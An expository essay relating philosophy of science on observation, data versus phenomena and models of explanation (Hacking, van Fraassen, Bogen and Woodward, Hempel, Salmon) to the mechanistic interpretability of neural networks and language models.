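# Observation, representation and intervention in scientific explanation, and in explaining machine learning models

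## What there is to explain in a trained model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such networks translate, hold conversations, write software and diagnose skin cancer from photographs. Anyone who has a network's file can read every number in it and record every intermediate result the network computes. Yet the people who build and study these networks say they do not know why the networks behave as they do. Philosophers of science have long disputed what it takes to observe something, what makes a description an explanation and what an experiment adds to observation, and researchers who try to explain networks now face the same disputes.

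Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He gives an ordinary example: when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at any precise level why it picks one word over another. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training but not the resulting behaviours. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading laboratory had a team working out what its own AI was doing. Philosophers without any commercial interest in making models seem mysterious report the same problem. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, write that scientists who know all the parameters of a network still do not understand its dynamics.

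### What a network consists of

The basic unit is the neuron, which only loosely resembles a brain cell. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed rule called an activation function (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Suppose a neuron receives 2 and 3, and its weights are 0.5 and −1. The sum is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. One common activation function turns every negative number into zero, so this neuron would pass on 0. The number a neuron passes on is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before it until the last layer gives the output. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

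Training sets the weights. They start random, so the first outputs are no better than chance. A formula called the loss function measures how far each output is from the desired one, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss. This repeats over millions or billions of examples. No person chooses the value of any particular weight. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that the largest version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, has 70 billion of these adjustable parameters.

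A language model is a network that receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics"). Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Nearly all recent language models are transformers, in which each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call this running state the residual stream. By the later layers, the vector for "it" may carry information about what "it" refers to in that particular text.

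For that to happen, attention heads have to move information from one token to another. Millière and Buckner describe the steps in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. For each token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others by multiplying them entry by entry and summing. It then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The head's output for the token is the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by its score. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head may put most of the weight for "it" on "class". Each layer has many heads running in parallel.

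After the last layer the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers (posttraining).

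### Why reading every number does not help much

One reason is the length of the computations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation epistemically opaque when it has too many steps for a person to follow in a reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz apply the term both to the training of a network and to each run of the trained network.

Length is only part of the problem, because a person could follow every multiplication and still not understand the model. According to Beisbart and Räz, we also lack a way to match the activity of the neurons to features that people recognise in the data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks by finding the internal parts and causal steps behind their behaviour. Amodei reports that when his colleagues in this field tried the obvious approach of examining single neurons in language models, they found a few that responded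 to one recognisable word or concept, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of many.

As Beisbart and Räz read them, Adrian Erasmus and colleagues hold roughly that a network is a causal system like any other, so tracing its causes already explains its output, and people lack only an interpretation that makes the explanation easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this rather stipulative, and point out that researchers in the field do not think they already have an explanation that only needs simplifying. Millière and Buckner go further, arguing that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function, but that this formula alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context. Who is right depends on what an explanation has to contain, and philosophers disagree about that. The disagreement changes little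 in practice, because both sides think people need more than the full list of numbers.

### Four things one may want explained

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin". A person who asks "Why did it do that?" could want quite different things explained. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and much confusion about networks comes from switching from one explanandum to another without noticing.

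A request for explanation may concern a single output, such as why a model gave a particular answer to a prompt. Amodei describes such an explanation, in which an internal pattern for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" triggers Austin. A mortgage applicant who asks why a program turned them down is also asking about a single output. Beisbart and Räz observe that people in this position usually want to know the reasons that would justify the decision, and for that they need some account of what produced it, but hardly a complete one.

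Or the request may concern a general ability, such as how the model answers two-step questions about any city and any state. The route through Texas does not settle this, since the model might handle the next question differently, perhaps by recalling a sentence from its training text. Correct answers do not settle it either, because many algorithms can carry out the same task, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a vast store of prepared ones. Language models are not machines of that sort, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. But they could still use many methods that fall between looking up an answer and working it out.

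An ability also needs careful description before anyone can explain it. "The model knows grammar" is too vague to explain. Researchers do better with a specific test, such as comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun, "cabinet", favours the wrong verb. If the model gives a higher probability to "are" here and in many sentences built the same way, researchers have a definite pattern to explain. Williams and colleagues make the general point that studying behaviour is part of the search for mechanisms and does not compete with it, because it identifies the phenomena that a mechanism has to account for.

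A third explanandum is the training itself, in particular why it produced this ability and not some other way of scoring well. The network's design alone cannot explain this. Both of Millière and Buckner's earlier papers cite experiments showing that deep networks can learn random labels for millions of data points, where there is no rule to find. A network that can do this could presumably have memorised much of its real training data too, so we need to explain why networks trained on real data often do well on new examples. Beisbart and Räz discuss a proposal that training balances accurate prediction against compression of the input. Even if this is true of training in general, it does not explain how a particular model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin".

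Finally, someone may want to understand the part of the world that the model learned about. Doctors who use a network to recognise melanoma may care much more about melanoma than about the network. An opaque model can identify cancerous tumours without improving anyone's understanding of them. It is disputed whether doctors have to understand the model before it can help them understand tumours. Beisbart and Räz cite Emily Sullivan for the view that the more serious problem is not knowing how the model relates to its subject.

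### "It just predicts the next token"

People often answer any of these questions by saying that the model only multiplies matrices (grids of numbers, here the weights) or that it only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call the mistake behind such answers the redescription fallacy, though what they criticize under that name differs slightly across their three papers.

Millière and Buckner's 2024 paper rejects the argument that a language model could not possibly model a human capacity such as reasoning because its operations are statistical calculations. That conclusion follows only if nothing that performs statistical calculations could have the capacity, which critics who make this argument have yet to show. Millière and Buckner give the example of a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings but still produces harmony. Their 2026 survey adds that people who say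 a model trained on next-token prediction does nothing else forget posttraining and confuse the objective that shaped the system with a complete description of what it does.

None of this yet shows that the deflationary description fails to *explain*, since a description might explain well without ruling anything out. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) gives a better argument on that point. One model might be trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, but the first is very good at saying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and not very good at saying how to whisk an egg. Next-token prediction is common to both models, so it cannot account for the difference between them, and any explanation of that difference has to mention something else.

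Grzankowski and colleagues also ask why the deflationary critic stops at "next-token predictor". If we should replace "question answerer" with "next-token predictor", then presumably we should replace "next-token predictor" with "number cruncher", since the computer is only doing linear algebra. Hardly anyone wants to take this second step, because the numbers were adjusted *so as to* predict tokens and it would be perverse to leave this out. But anyone who rejects the step for that reason accepts that a lower-level description can be true and still omit what matters.

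Another of their arguments seems weaker, at least as an answer to the present question. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to develop it as one. Posttraining, they argue, similarly gives a language model new functions beyond prediction. They may well be right about what the system is for, but this explains little about how it works, and it does not cover abilities such as translation that can appear in pretraining alone. Their positive suggestion, that models also learn a network of associations among tokens, indicates roughly where an explanation might be found but does not yet provide one.

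Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), insists that next-token prediction is what a language model does, as "an engineering fact". But he is struck that predicting tokens should be *sufficient* for solving reasoning problems the model has not seen, and he asks how that is possible. A person can accept his view of what the model does and still think that nearly everything remains to be explained. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also finds some truth in the slogan that language models predict the next token, but warns against describing a whole deployed system by its training objective. The slogan applies equally well to a system that lets a language model query genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, and to language models without such tools, which scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

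Low-level facts can explain a model's behaviour. GPT-3 receives "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", and Millière and Buckner think this explains much of why such models can do poorly at arithmetic on longer numbers. Because tokenisation varies from number to number, it can help explain why a model gets one sum right and another wrong.

### Observing, representing, intervening

Attempts to do more than redescribe a model rely on observation, representation and intervention, which philosophers disputed long before anyone trained a language model. The question about observation is whether a researcher who records activations has observed anything beyond the numbers, such as the network's use of a concept. The question about representation is what would make an internal state stand for Texas, rather than merely tend to occur when Texas comes up. The question about intervention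 is what a researcher learns by changing an internal state that they could not have learned from any amount of recording.

The philosopher Ian Hacking made the contrast between representation and intervention prominent with *Representing and Intervening* (1983), a book best known for its treatment of microscopes and its argument that scientists may believe in the entities they can manipulate. "Representing" in his title refers to scientists building theories and models of the world. Researchers who study networks do this too. Their diagram of a network's route from "Dallas" to "Austin", for example, represents the network. But they also have to ask whether the network's own internal states represent anything, and a researcher who labels one of those states "Texas" has already assumed that it does.

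## What counts as scientific observation

A researcher who records a network's activations sees numbers on a screen. The logical empiricists, who shaped mid-twentieth-century philosophy of science, would presumably have said that the researcher observes only the numbers, and that any claim that the network uses a concept belongs to theory. They distinguished observation from theory because they wanted to use observations to judge between theories without relying on any of those theories.

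### Observation sentences and theoretical terms

The logical empiricists treated a theory as a system of sentences. Some of its terms, such as "electron", refer to things that nobody can perceive, while others refer to what people perceive directly. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the group, took a narrow view of perception, giving "blue" and "hard" as examples of observable properties. Correspondence rules connect the two kinds of terms. One of Carnap's examples, cited in Bogen and Woodward's *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), links an electromagnetic oscillation of a specified frequency to a visible greenish-blue colour. To test a theory, scientists use such rules to derive an observation sentence from its laws, then check whether the sentence is true.

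Some philosophers held that an observation sentence reports the observer's own experience, on the grounds that people can be certain only of how things appear to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026), Carl Hempel rejected this view because nobody else can check such a report. If a chemist describes how a litmus solution looked to her, her colleagues cannot tell whether they would use the same words for the same experience. Hempel wanted observation sentences to report facts that several people can confirm, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial. This requirement also had a political purpose. Nazis claimed that physics suited to Einstein and "his kind" should not be taught to German students, and the logical empiricists replied that evidence bears on a theory in the same way whoever collects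 it.

### What theory-ladenness threatens

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, several philosophers argued that no observation is neutral in this way. Norwood Russell Hanson held that seeing is itself "theory-laden", so that a microbiologist at a microscope may report a Golgi body (a part of the cell) where someone untrained would report a shape. Thomas Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that Aristotle saw a swinging stone as constrained fall, while Galileo saw it as a pendulum. If scientists with rival theories see different things, they seem to have no shared evidence to settle their dispute.

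Nola complained in *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge* (1986) that the word "ladenness" was used for too many different connections between theory and observation. It can refer to at least three claims: that theory shapes what people perceive, that it shapes how they describe their data, and that nobody can trust an instrument without relying on some theory.

Kuhn based the claim about perception on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards. People who were shown a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one. Siegel and Silins point out in *Theory Dependence and Observation* that this result does not show whether the card *looked* red or whether people merely judged that it was an ordinary card. How something looks can differ from what a person judges it to be. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example,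 two equal lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

Scientists' expectations sometimes mislead them. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began to draw the splashes of falling drops from what he saw by flashes of light, and he drew them as symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find irregular splats. He then found that some of his old drawings had been irregular too, and that he had dismissed them as accidents. But people do not see only what they expect. Siegel and Silins give the example of astronomers who prepared for the 1874 transit of Venus by training on models that showed a "black drop" effect, a stretching of the planet's image. Most of them did not see the effect during the transit.

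Scientists can also find out when expectation is affecting what observers report. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory in Vienna watched a screen for faint flashes from charged particles and reported flashes that Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge could not find. James Chadwick visited from Cambridge and had the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched between normal conditions and a setup in which no particles could reach it. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. So the influence of theory on perception can threaten particular tests, but people who disagree about the physics can still agree on how to check for it.

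Theory does less harm when it affects how scientists describe data than when it determines which data they record. A doctor may report red spots, measles symptoms or a case of measles, and a colleague who disputes the diagnosis can still agree that the patient has red spots. Joseph Priestley measured what he took to be the phlogiston in a gas by adding nitric oxide to a sample held over water and noting the change in the water level. Antoine Lavoisier, who came to think that there was no phlogiston and that the test indicated oxygen, reported the same water levels. By contrast, Kuhn imagined an Aristotelian who timed how long a swinging stone took to come to rest and ignored the time per swing. Later scientists could not recover the time per swing from those records, because nobody had measured it.

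A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever only if certain claims about thermometers are true, even if the nurse has never thought about them. In this sense all scientific evidence depends on theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers now tend to accept this and ask why it should be a problem. Even assuming the theory under test need not be a problem. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he designed his oil-drop experiment and described its results, but he could still have measured charges with no common unit.

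In a study of orgasm in female stumptail macaques, the researcher used the male's heart rate as the signal to start recording. Most of these orgasms occur during sex among females, so the equipment could not have recorded most of them. He had assumed that only orgasms connected with reproduction were important, and his data could not have shown him otherwise. Assumptions threaten a test only when they fix its result in advance.

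Some cases are harder to judge. Physicists use models derived from general relativity to extract the signals of colliding black holes from their detector data, so treating the extracted signals as proof of the models would be circular. But they can check whether the data look like noise once the signal is subtracted, or whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal give the same masses for the black holes. These checks could reveal a problem if relativity were badly wrong here.

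### Maxwell's continuum and van Fraassen's line

Grover Maxwell made a different argument against the logical empiricists in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962). He imagines a scientist called Jones who lives before the invention of the microscope and explains infection by tiny organisms, which Jones names "crobes". Jones's measures against them cut the death rate by 40 per cent. Philosophers of the day call the crobes convenient fictions because nobody could ever observe them. Then someone invents the microscope, and the philosophers have to reconsider.

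Maxwell argues that there is no principled place to draw a line between observation and inference. People look through a vacuum, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one, and each step differs only slightly from the last. If using an instrument turned observation into inference, a person looking through a closed window could only infer that it was raining, and would have to open the window to observe it. The objects also form a continuum, since molecules range from hydrogen, through proteins and viruses, to a diamond that anyone can hold. Maxwell accepts that scientists draw lines for convenience. For example, someone testing a powerful microscope might count what a weaker one shows as observed. But he thinks it would be absurd if moving such a line changed whether a thing exists.

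In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen replied that "observable" is vague but still has clear cases on both sides, as "bald" does. On his view, which he calls constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they say about observable things is true. Scientists who accept a theory need to believe only that much, and may remain agnostic about the rest. Something is observable if people like us would perceive it unaided were it in front of us. Jupiter's moons are observable because astronauts could go and look at them. A blood platelet is not, because it is too small to see unaided, however close we get.

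Van Fraassen limits observation to unaided perception, and he defends this limit by comparing the vapour trail of a jet with the track of an electron in a cloud chamber. Both form by similar physical processes. But someone who infers a jet from its trail can look ahead of the trail and see the jet, or wait for it to land, whereas nobody can ever check the electron in this way. He would rather not believe in what no one could check by looking. However, to believe that a theory is empirically adequate is to believe that it is correct about everything observable at any time, including what nobody will ever observe. Van Fraassen therefore already allows beliefs that go well beyond the evidence. He needs some reason why the risk becomes unreasonable exactly where human eyesight fails, since that limit seems to be a fact about us rather than about the things being observed.

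### Hacking's case for microscopes

If van Fraassen is right, we can claim only that what we see through a microscope are images (Larraín 2024). In *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking argues against this from what people do in laboratories. He does not simply side with Maxwell, who thought strong microscopes differ from weak ones only in degree. Ernst Abbe showed in 1873 that a light microscope forms its image by recombining light that the specimen has diffracted, which is not how we see a tree through a window. Later microscopes use polarised light, fluorescence or electrons. Hacking therefore needs reasons to trust microscopes that don't depend on their being like ordinary looking.

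Hacking begins with an object whose pattern is known, the tiny metal grid on which microscopists mount specimens. A manufacturer draws a large grid by hand in ink, with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the same squares and letters. Hacking finds it impossible to doubt seriously that the disc has this pattern, since people made it that way.

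This argument is not quite enough by itself. Hacking says the manufacturing process is reliable because we can check the discs with a microscope, but the microscope is what van Fraassen doubts. A constructive empiricist could accept the large drawing, the small disc and the image, and say only that our theory of how they are connected has been adequate so far.

The argument gets much stronger when Hacking adds that a dozen kinds of microscope show the same letters and that many of them work on unrelated physical principles. He had seen this kind of agreement settle a question about blood platelets. Electron microscopes show small dots in them, which biologists call dense bodies, and these might have been artifacts produced by the instrument. Hacking's teacher Richard Skaer expected to prove that they were. He photographed platelets on a lettered grid with an electron microscope, then stained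 them and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same places, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common, so it would be what Hacking calls a "preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern.

Microscopists also interfere with what they observe. They push a fine glass needle through a cell wall, turn a screw that is large enough to see and handle, and watch fluid come out of the needle inside the cell. If the image were only a pattern made by the lenses, it would be hard to explain why it changes just as someone injecting a cell would expect.

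These arguments give Skaer good reason to believe that there is some structure in the platelet at each dot, but they do not show what that structure is or does. Hacking says that biochemists have to find that out. The arguments also depend on good instruments. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory, and Hacking thinks this was sensible because the microscopes of the time mostly showed their own distortions.

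Hacking also argues that people need optical theory to build a microscope but can learn to use one without it, by practising until they can tell a speck of dust from a gland. For years researchers thought that the field emission microscope showed the shadows of molecules. When physicists later decided that it worked by diffraction, researchers still trusted its pictures. This is compatible with the point about thermometers, because Hacking is describing what a microscopist has to *know*, while that point concerns what has to be *true* for the readings to be good evidence.

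### Observing the inside of the Sun

Dudley Shapere, in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), defines direct observation without reference to the senses. He proposes that we directly observe something when information travels from it to a suitable receptor without interference. He uses this definition to defend physicists who say they directly observe the Sun's core by detecting neutrinos, particles that nuclear reactions in the core produce and that hardly interact with matter. Their detector was a vat of cleaning fluid a mile under the Black Hills of South Dakota. A few neutrinos turned chlorine in the fluid into radioactive argon, which the physicists flushed out with helium and measured with Geiger counters. Light from the core doesn't meet Shapere's condition because matter absorbs and re-emits it countless times on its way to the surface, while a neutrino most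 likely comes straight through.

That "most likely" causes difficulty. *Shapere on Observation* objects that the examples are matters of probability while the definition is all or nothing, and that even a version based on how *much* the information changes along the way does not give a sufficient condition for observing. Bogen and Woodward think the word "information" has no definite meaning here. They add that a thing is not visible just because it is among the causes of what someone sees. If it were, we could see people's grandfathers by looking at them. Norton, in *Experience generalized*, is closer to Shapere, and holds that the authority of experience has always come from an unbroken physical connection with the object, not from the sense organs as such.

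The Stanford Encyclopedia entry recommends giving up the question of what counts as observation, and suggests speaking of "empirical data" and "empirical results" instead. In functional brain imaging, for example, a scanner picks up radio signals, software estimates blood oxygen from them, and researchers rely on further assumptions to get from oxygen to the activity of neurons and then to a coloured picture. A researcher does look at the colours, but that matters far less than whether the physical process and the calculations connect the picture to the brain in the right way. The entry describes a field that has largely stopped looking for a pure observational basis and now studies how scientists produce, correct and reuse data. Some of the recent work it cites questions whether experiments are always better than observations for learning about causes.

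By Shapere's standard, a neural network's activations are about as observable as anything could be, since software copies them out with almost no interference. But observing them does little to show whether a layer encodes grammatical number. That has to be inferred from the recorded activations, and Bogen and Woodward give the most useful account of such inferences.

### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward start from a sentence that the philosopher Ernest Nagel had offered as a law about observable things, "lead melts at 327 degrees C". They reply that nobody observes this. A chemist puts powdered lead in a thin tube with a temperature sensor outside, watches for the tube to change colour, and takes a reading. Repeated readings differ, even with good equipment. Suppose that five of them are 327.3, 327.6, 327.4, 327.8 and 327.4. The mean is 327.5, which is not one of the readings. The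 standard deviation *s*, which measures their spread, is 0.2, and so the standard error of the mean is

*s* / √*n* = 0.2 / √5 ≈ 0.09

The chemist then reports a melting point of about 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees. This step relies on assumptions about the small disturbances that cause the scatter, for instance that they are independent and equally likely to raise or lower a reading. The chemist cannot confirm these assumptions by looking more closely at the thermometer.

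Bogen and Woodward call the temperature readings *data* and the melting point of lead a *phenomenon*. Data are records that people can inspect, and each results from many causes specific to one occasion, such as the purity of the sample and the observer's reaction time. A phenomenon is stable and occurs in many settings. Theories explain phenomena, so a theory of the structure of lead should explain why it melts near 327 degrees, but it would be unreasonable to expect the theory to explain why the fourth reading was 327.8.

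Because phenomena are stable, different kinds of data should reveal the same phenomenon. In 1973 physicists at CERN, near Geneva, found evidence of weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, in roughly 100 of about 290,000 bubble-chamber photographs. Physicists at an American laboratory found such evidence in 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. Bogen and Woodward say that scientists should suspect an artifact if an effect appears in only one very specialised body of data or changes greatly with the method of detection. This is close to Hacking's argument about the dense bodies, but it does not require anyone to see anything.

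They also use the distinction to argue against van Fraassen. If theories had to fit what people observe, they say, a theory of lead would have to fit the scatter of readings. This seems a little unfair, since van Fraassen counts lumps of lead as observable, not only readings. Their other point is harder for him to answer. If good data can justify belief in a phenomenon nobody perceives, he needs some other reason for refusing to believe in atoms.

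Scientists sometimes have to explain a single reading. Millikan wrote "Publish" beside his data for one oil drop. He then calculated a charge that disagreed with his other results, wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out without saying why. Anyone who discards a reading should explain what went wrong with it, and disagreement with the expected answer doesn't explain that.

### What one run of a network shows

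Suppose a language model processes "The keys to the cabinet" and a researcher records the activations of one layer. Those activations are data. The claim that the layer encodes grammatical number describes a proposed phenomenon, because it is supposed to hold for many sentences.

The comparison with lead is inexact because a researcher can trace every multiplication behind an activation and can usually rerun the model and get the same numbers, whereas a chemist can never list everything that affected a reading. Bogen and Woodward's main reason for not trying to explain individual data therefore does not apply here. But the activations still depend on everything else about the sentence, including its length, topic and spelling, and a researcher cannot tell from a single run which of these a given number reflects.

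The researcher therefore compares many sentences, and the result depends on which ones. If every plural noun in the set ends in "s", a difference between singular and plural sentences might reflect spelling rather than number. Adding "children" and "mice" would help to separate spelling from number. Testing only short sentences with the noun next to the verb would not show whether the layer tracks number across an intervening phrase such as "to the cabinet". This would be a milder version of the mistake in the macaque study, because the choice of what to record would rule out some answers.

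The result also depends on the coordinates, meaning the quantities the researcher uses to describe the activations. In a layer of only two neurons, for example, three singular sentences might give the pairs (2, 1), (5, 4) and (8, 7), and three plural ones (1, 2), (4, 5) and (7, 8). On each neuron, the singular and plural values alternate, so no cut-off separates them. But the first value minus the second is 1 for every singular sentence and −1 for every plural one. A researcher would therefore find a perfect sign of grammatical number by looking at the difference, but no clear sign by looking at the neurons one at a time.

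The same six points show why it matters which metric the researcher uses to measure how similar two activations are. By ordinary distance, the nearest neighbour of each singular point is a plural one. For example, (2, 1) is about 1.4 from (1, 2) and about 4.2 from (5, 4). If the researcher instead compares the angles of lines drawn from zero to each point, every point's nearest neighbour has the same grammatical number. The activations are identical in both cases, but the layer seems to ignore grammatical number under the first metric and to sort by it under the second.

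The researcher's choices do not make the claim about the layer arbitrary, since the chemist also had to choose a way of averaging. But the researcher has to show that those choices did not guarantee the answer. This is a serious worry in a real network, because with thousands of neurons and a few dozen sentences, some weighted sum of the neurons will separate almost any two groups of sentences, even groups picked by coin toss. The separation is evidence only if it also works on sentences that were not used to find it.

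Agreement between methods also helps, though perhaps less than it helped Skaer, whose two microscopes formed images by unrelated physical processes and so were unlikely to produce the same error. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, and a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features, may work differently and still start from the same recorded activations. If all the plural nouns in the researcher's sentences end in "s", both methods can detect that spelling rather than grammatical number.

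## What an explanation must contain

Showing that a layer of a language model encodes grammatical number does not by itself explain why the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", because later layers might not use what this layer encodes. A field guide to birds can also describe a species accurately without explaining anything about it. Philosophers of science have proposed several accounts of what an explanation contains that a mere description lacks. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that standard accounts apply to neural networks as they do to anything else in science.

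### Explanation as deduction from laws

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain something by deducing it from laws of nature. On their *deductive-nomological* model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), an explanation has this form:

L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ (laws)

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular conditions)

Therefore E (the explanandum)

The laws and conditions together make up the explanans, the part that does the explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, these premises must be true, E must follow from them by deduction, and the deduction must require at least one of the laws. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of the Sun and Mars, and the present position and velocity of both entail where Mars will be a year from now, so anyone who knew these premises could expect to find it there. Hempel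 thought that we understand why something happened when we see that the laws and conditions gave us reason to expect it.

Some true generalisations are not laws. Even if all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 were bald, that would not explain why one particular member was. The law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure, however, helps to explain why a heated sample expanded. Hempel never defined the difference satisfactorily, and no later definition is generally accepted. The lack of an accepted definition is awkward for sciences such as biology. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two versions of a gene has a probability of 0.5 of ending up in a given sex cell. This generalisation has exceptions, so it may not be a law, but biologists still use it in explanations.

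The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that people often explain things without citing any law, as when someone says that his knee hitting the desk caused an inkwell to tip over. Hempel replied that a speaker who says "caused" tacitly claims that some law connects such knocks with such spills. Without that claim, the speaker would only be reporting that one event followed another. Hempel's reply relies on the assumption that causation consists, roughly, in laws connecting events.

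Many laws give only probabilities, and for these Hempel proposed the *inductive-statistical* model:

The probability of recovery, given a strep infection treated with penicillin, is *r*

Jones had a strep infection and took penicillin

Therefore, with support *r*, Jones recovered

The premises do not entail that Jones recovered, but they make it likely if *r* is high. On Hempel's model, they do not explain his recovery if *r* is below 0.5.

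### Deductions that explain nothing

Consider a flagpole 10 metres high, with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so

shadow = height / tan 45° = 10 / 1 = 10 metres

This satisfies Hempel's conditions and seems to explain the length of the shadow. But the same law and the same angle, together with the length of the shadow, also entail the height of the pole:

height = shadow × tan 45° = 10 × 1 = 10 metres

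Nobody thinks a pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 10 metres long, although deducing the height from the shadow meets every condition that deducing the shadow from the height does.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon described a different kind of failure, writing that irrelevant premises are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". In his example, no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them. It follows that Jones does not get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he would not have got pregnant without them either.

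A third well-known case involves a barometer. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading drops sharply. We could then deduce this evening's storm from this afternoon's reading, but the reading does not explain the storm, since a fall in air pressure caused both. If storms follow only nine times out of ten, the reading satisfies the inductive-statistical model instead, but still does not explain the storm.

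These deductions seem to fail because they do not cite causes. Hempel could not simply require explanations to cite causes, since he hoped to account for causation in terms of laws, and the law about light connects the pole with the shadow in both directions. Later philosophers either looked for something in causation that laws leave out, or tried to rule out the bad deductions without mentioning causes.

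### Salmon on relevance and causal processes

Salmon's first proposal was that an explanation of an outcome lists the factors that are statistically relevant to it. Within a population A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. Among women they are relevant.

Suppose that the air pressure falls on 20 of 100 days, and that storms follow on 16 of those 20 days (80 per cent) and on 4 of the other 80 (5 per cent). An unreliable barometer drops on 15 of the 20 low-pressure days and, by mistake, on 20 of the others. If 12 of those 15 days and 1 of those 20 are stormy, storms follow 13 of the barometer's 35 drops (37 per cent) but only 7 of the 65 days without a drop (11 per cent). So the reading is relevant when we know nothing else. Once we know whether the pressure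 has fallen, however, the reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm, which is 80 per cent if the pressure has fallen and 5 per cent if it has not. Philosophers say that the pressure *screens off* the reading from the storm.

On this account, an explanation doesn't have to make its outcome probable. If only 20 per cent of treated patients recover quickly, the relevant facts about a patient explain her quick recovery, and the same facts would have explained a slow one. Many people find this hard to accept. Salmon argued that if an outcome is really a matter of chance, nothing further distinguishes the patients who recover quickly from those who don't, so we understand both results equally well.

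The flagpole is a more serious problem, because statistical relevance is symmetric. If a tall pole raises the probability of a long shadow, a long shadow also raises the probability of a tall pole. The statistics also cannot show that air pressure is a common cause of the barometer's drop and the storm. We would find the same pattern of relevance if the barometer's drop *caused* the pressure to fall, and the pressure then caused the storm. We reject that possibility using knowledge of barometers that is not in the statistics.

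By 1984 Salmon had given up trying to define causation by statistics alone. He now held that to explain an event is to trace the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process is one that can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball stays there as the ball flies, whereas a distortion made in a moving shadow at one place disappears unless someone keeps producing it. Light that passes the flagpole travels on to the ground, but nothing comparable travels from the shadow to the pole. Similarly, physical processes lead from the weather to the barometer, but no relevant ones lead from the barometer to the weather.

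Christopher Hitchcock objected that this account leaves out relevance, which Salmon had wanted to capture. When Jones swallows his pills, they dissolve and enter his bloodstream. This is a causal process, but the pills are irrelevant to his not being pregnant. Similarly, a chalked cue ball carries both chalk and momentum into a collision with another ball. Only the momentum explains how the balls move afterwards, but the chalk is also a mark. Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and suggested requiring both a connecting process and statistical relevance. This excludes the pills, since they are statistically irrelevant to pregnancy in men. However, he did not work out the suggestion in detail, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it might not always settle which features of a process matter.

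When a gas expands into a larger container, nobody can trace its 6 × 10²³ molecules. Even a complete trace would omit the fact that a vast number of other molecular paths would have led to the same final pressure. That fact seems to be an important part of why the gas ends up at that pressure, and a shorter description in terms of temperature and volume includes it.

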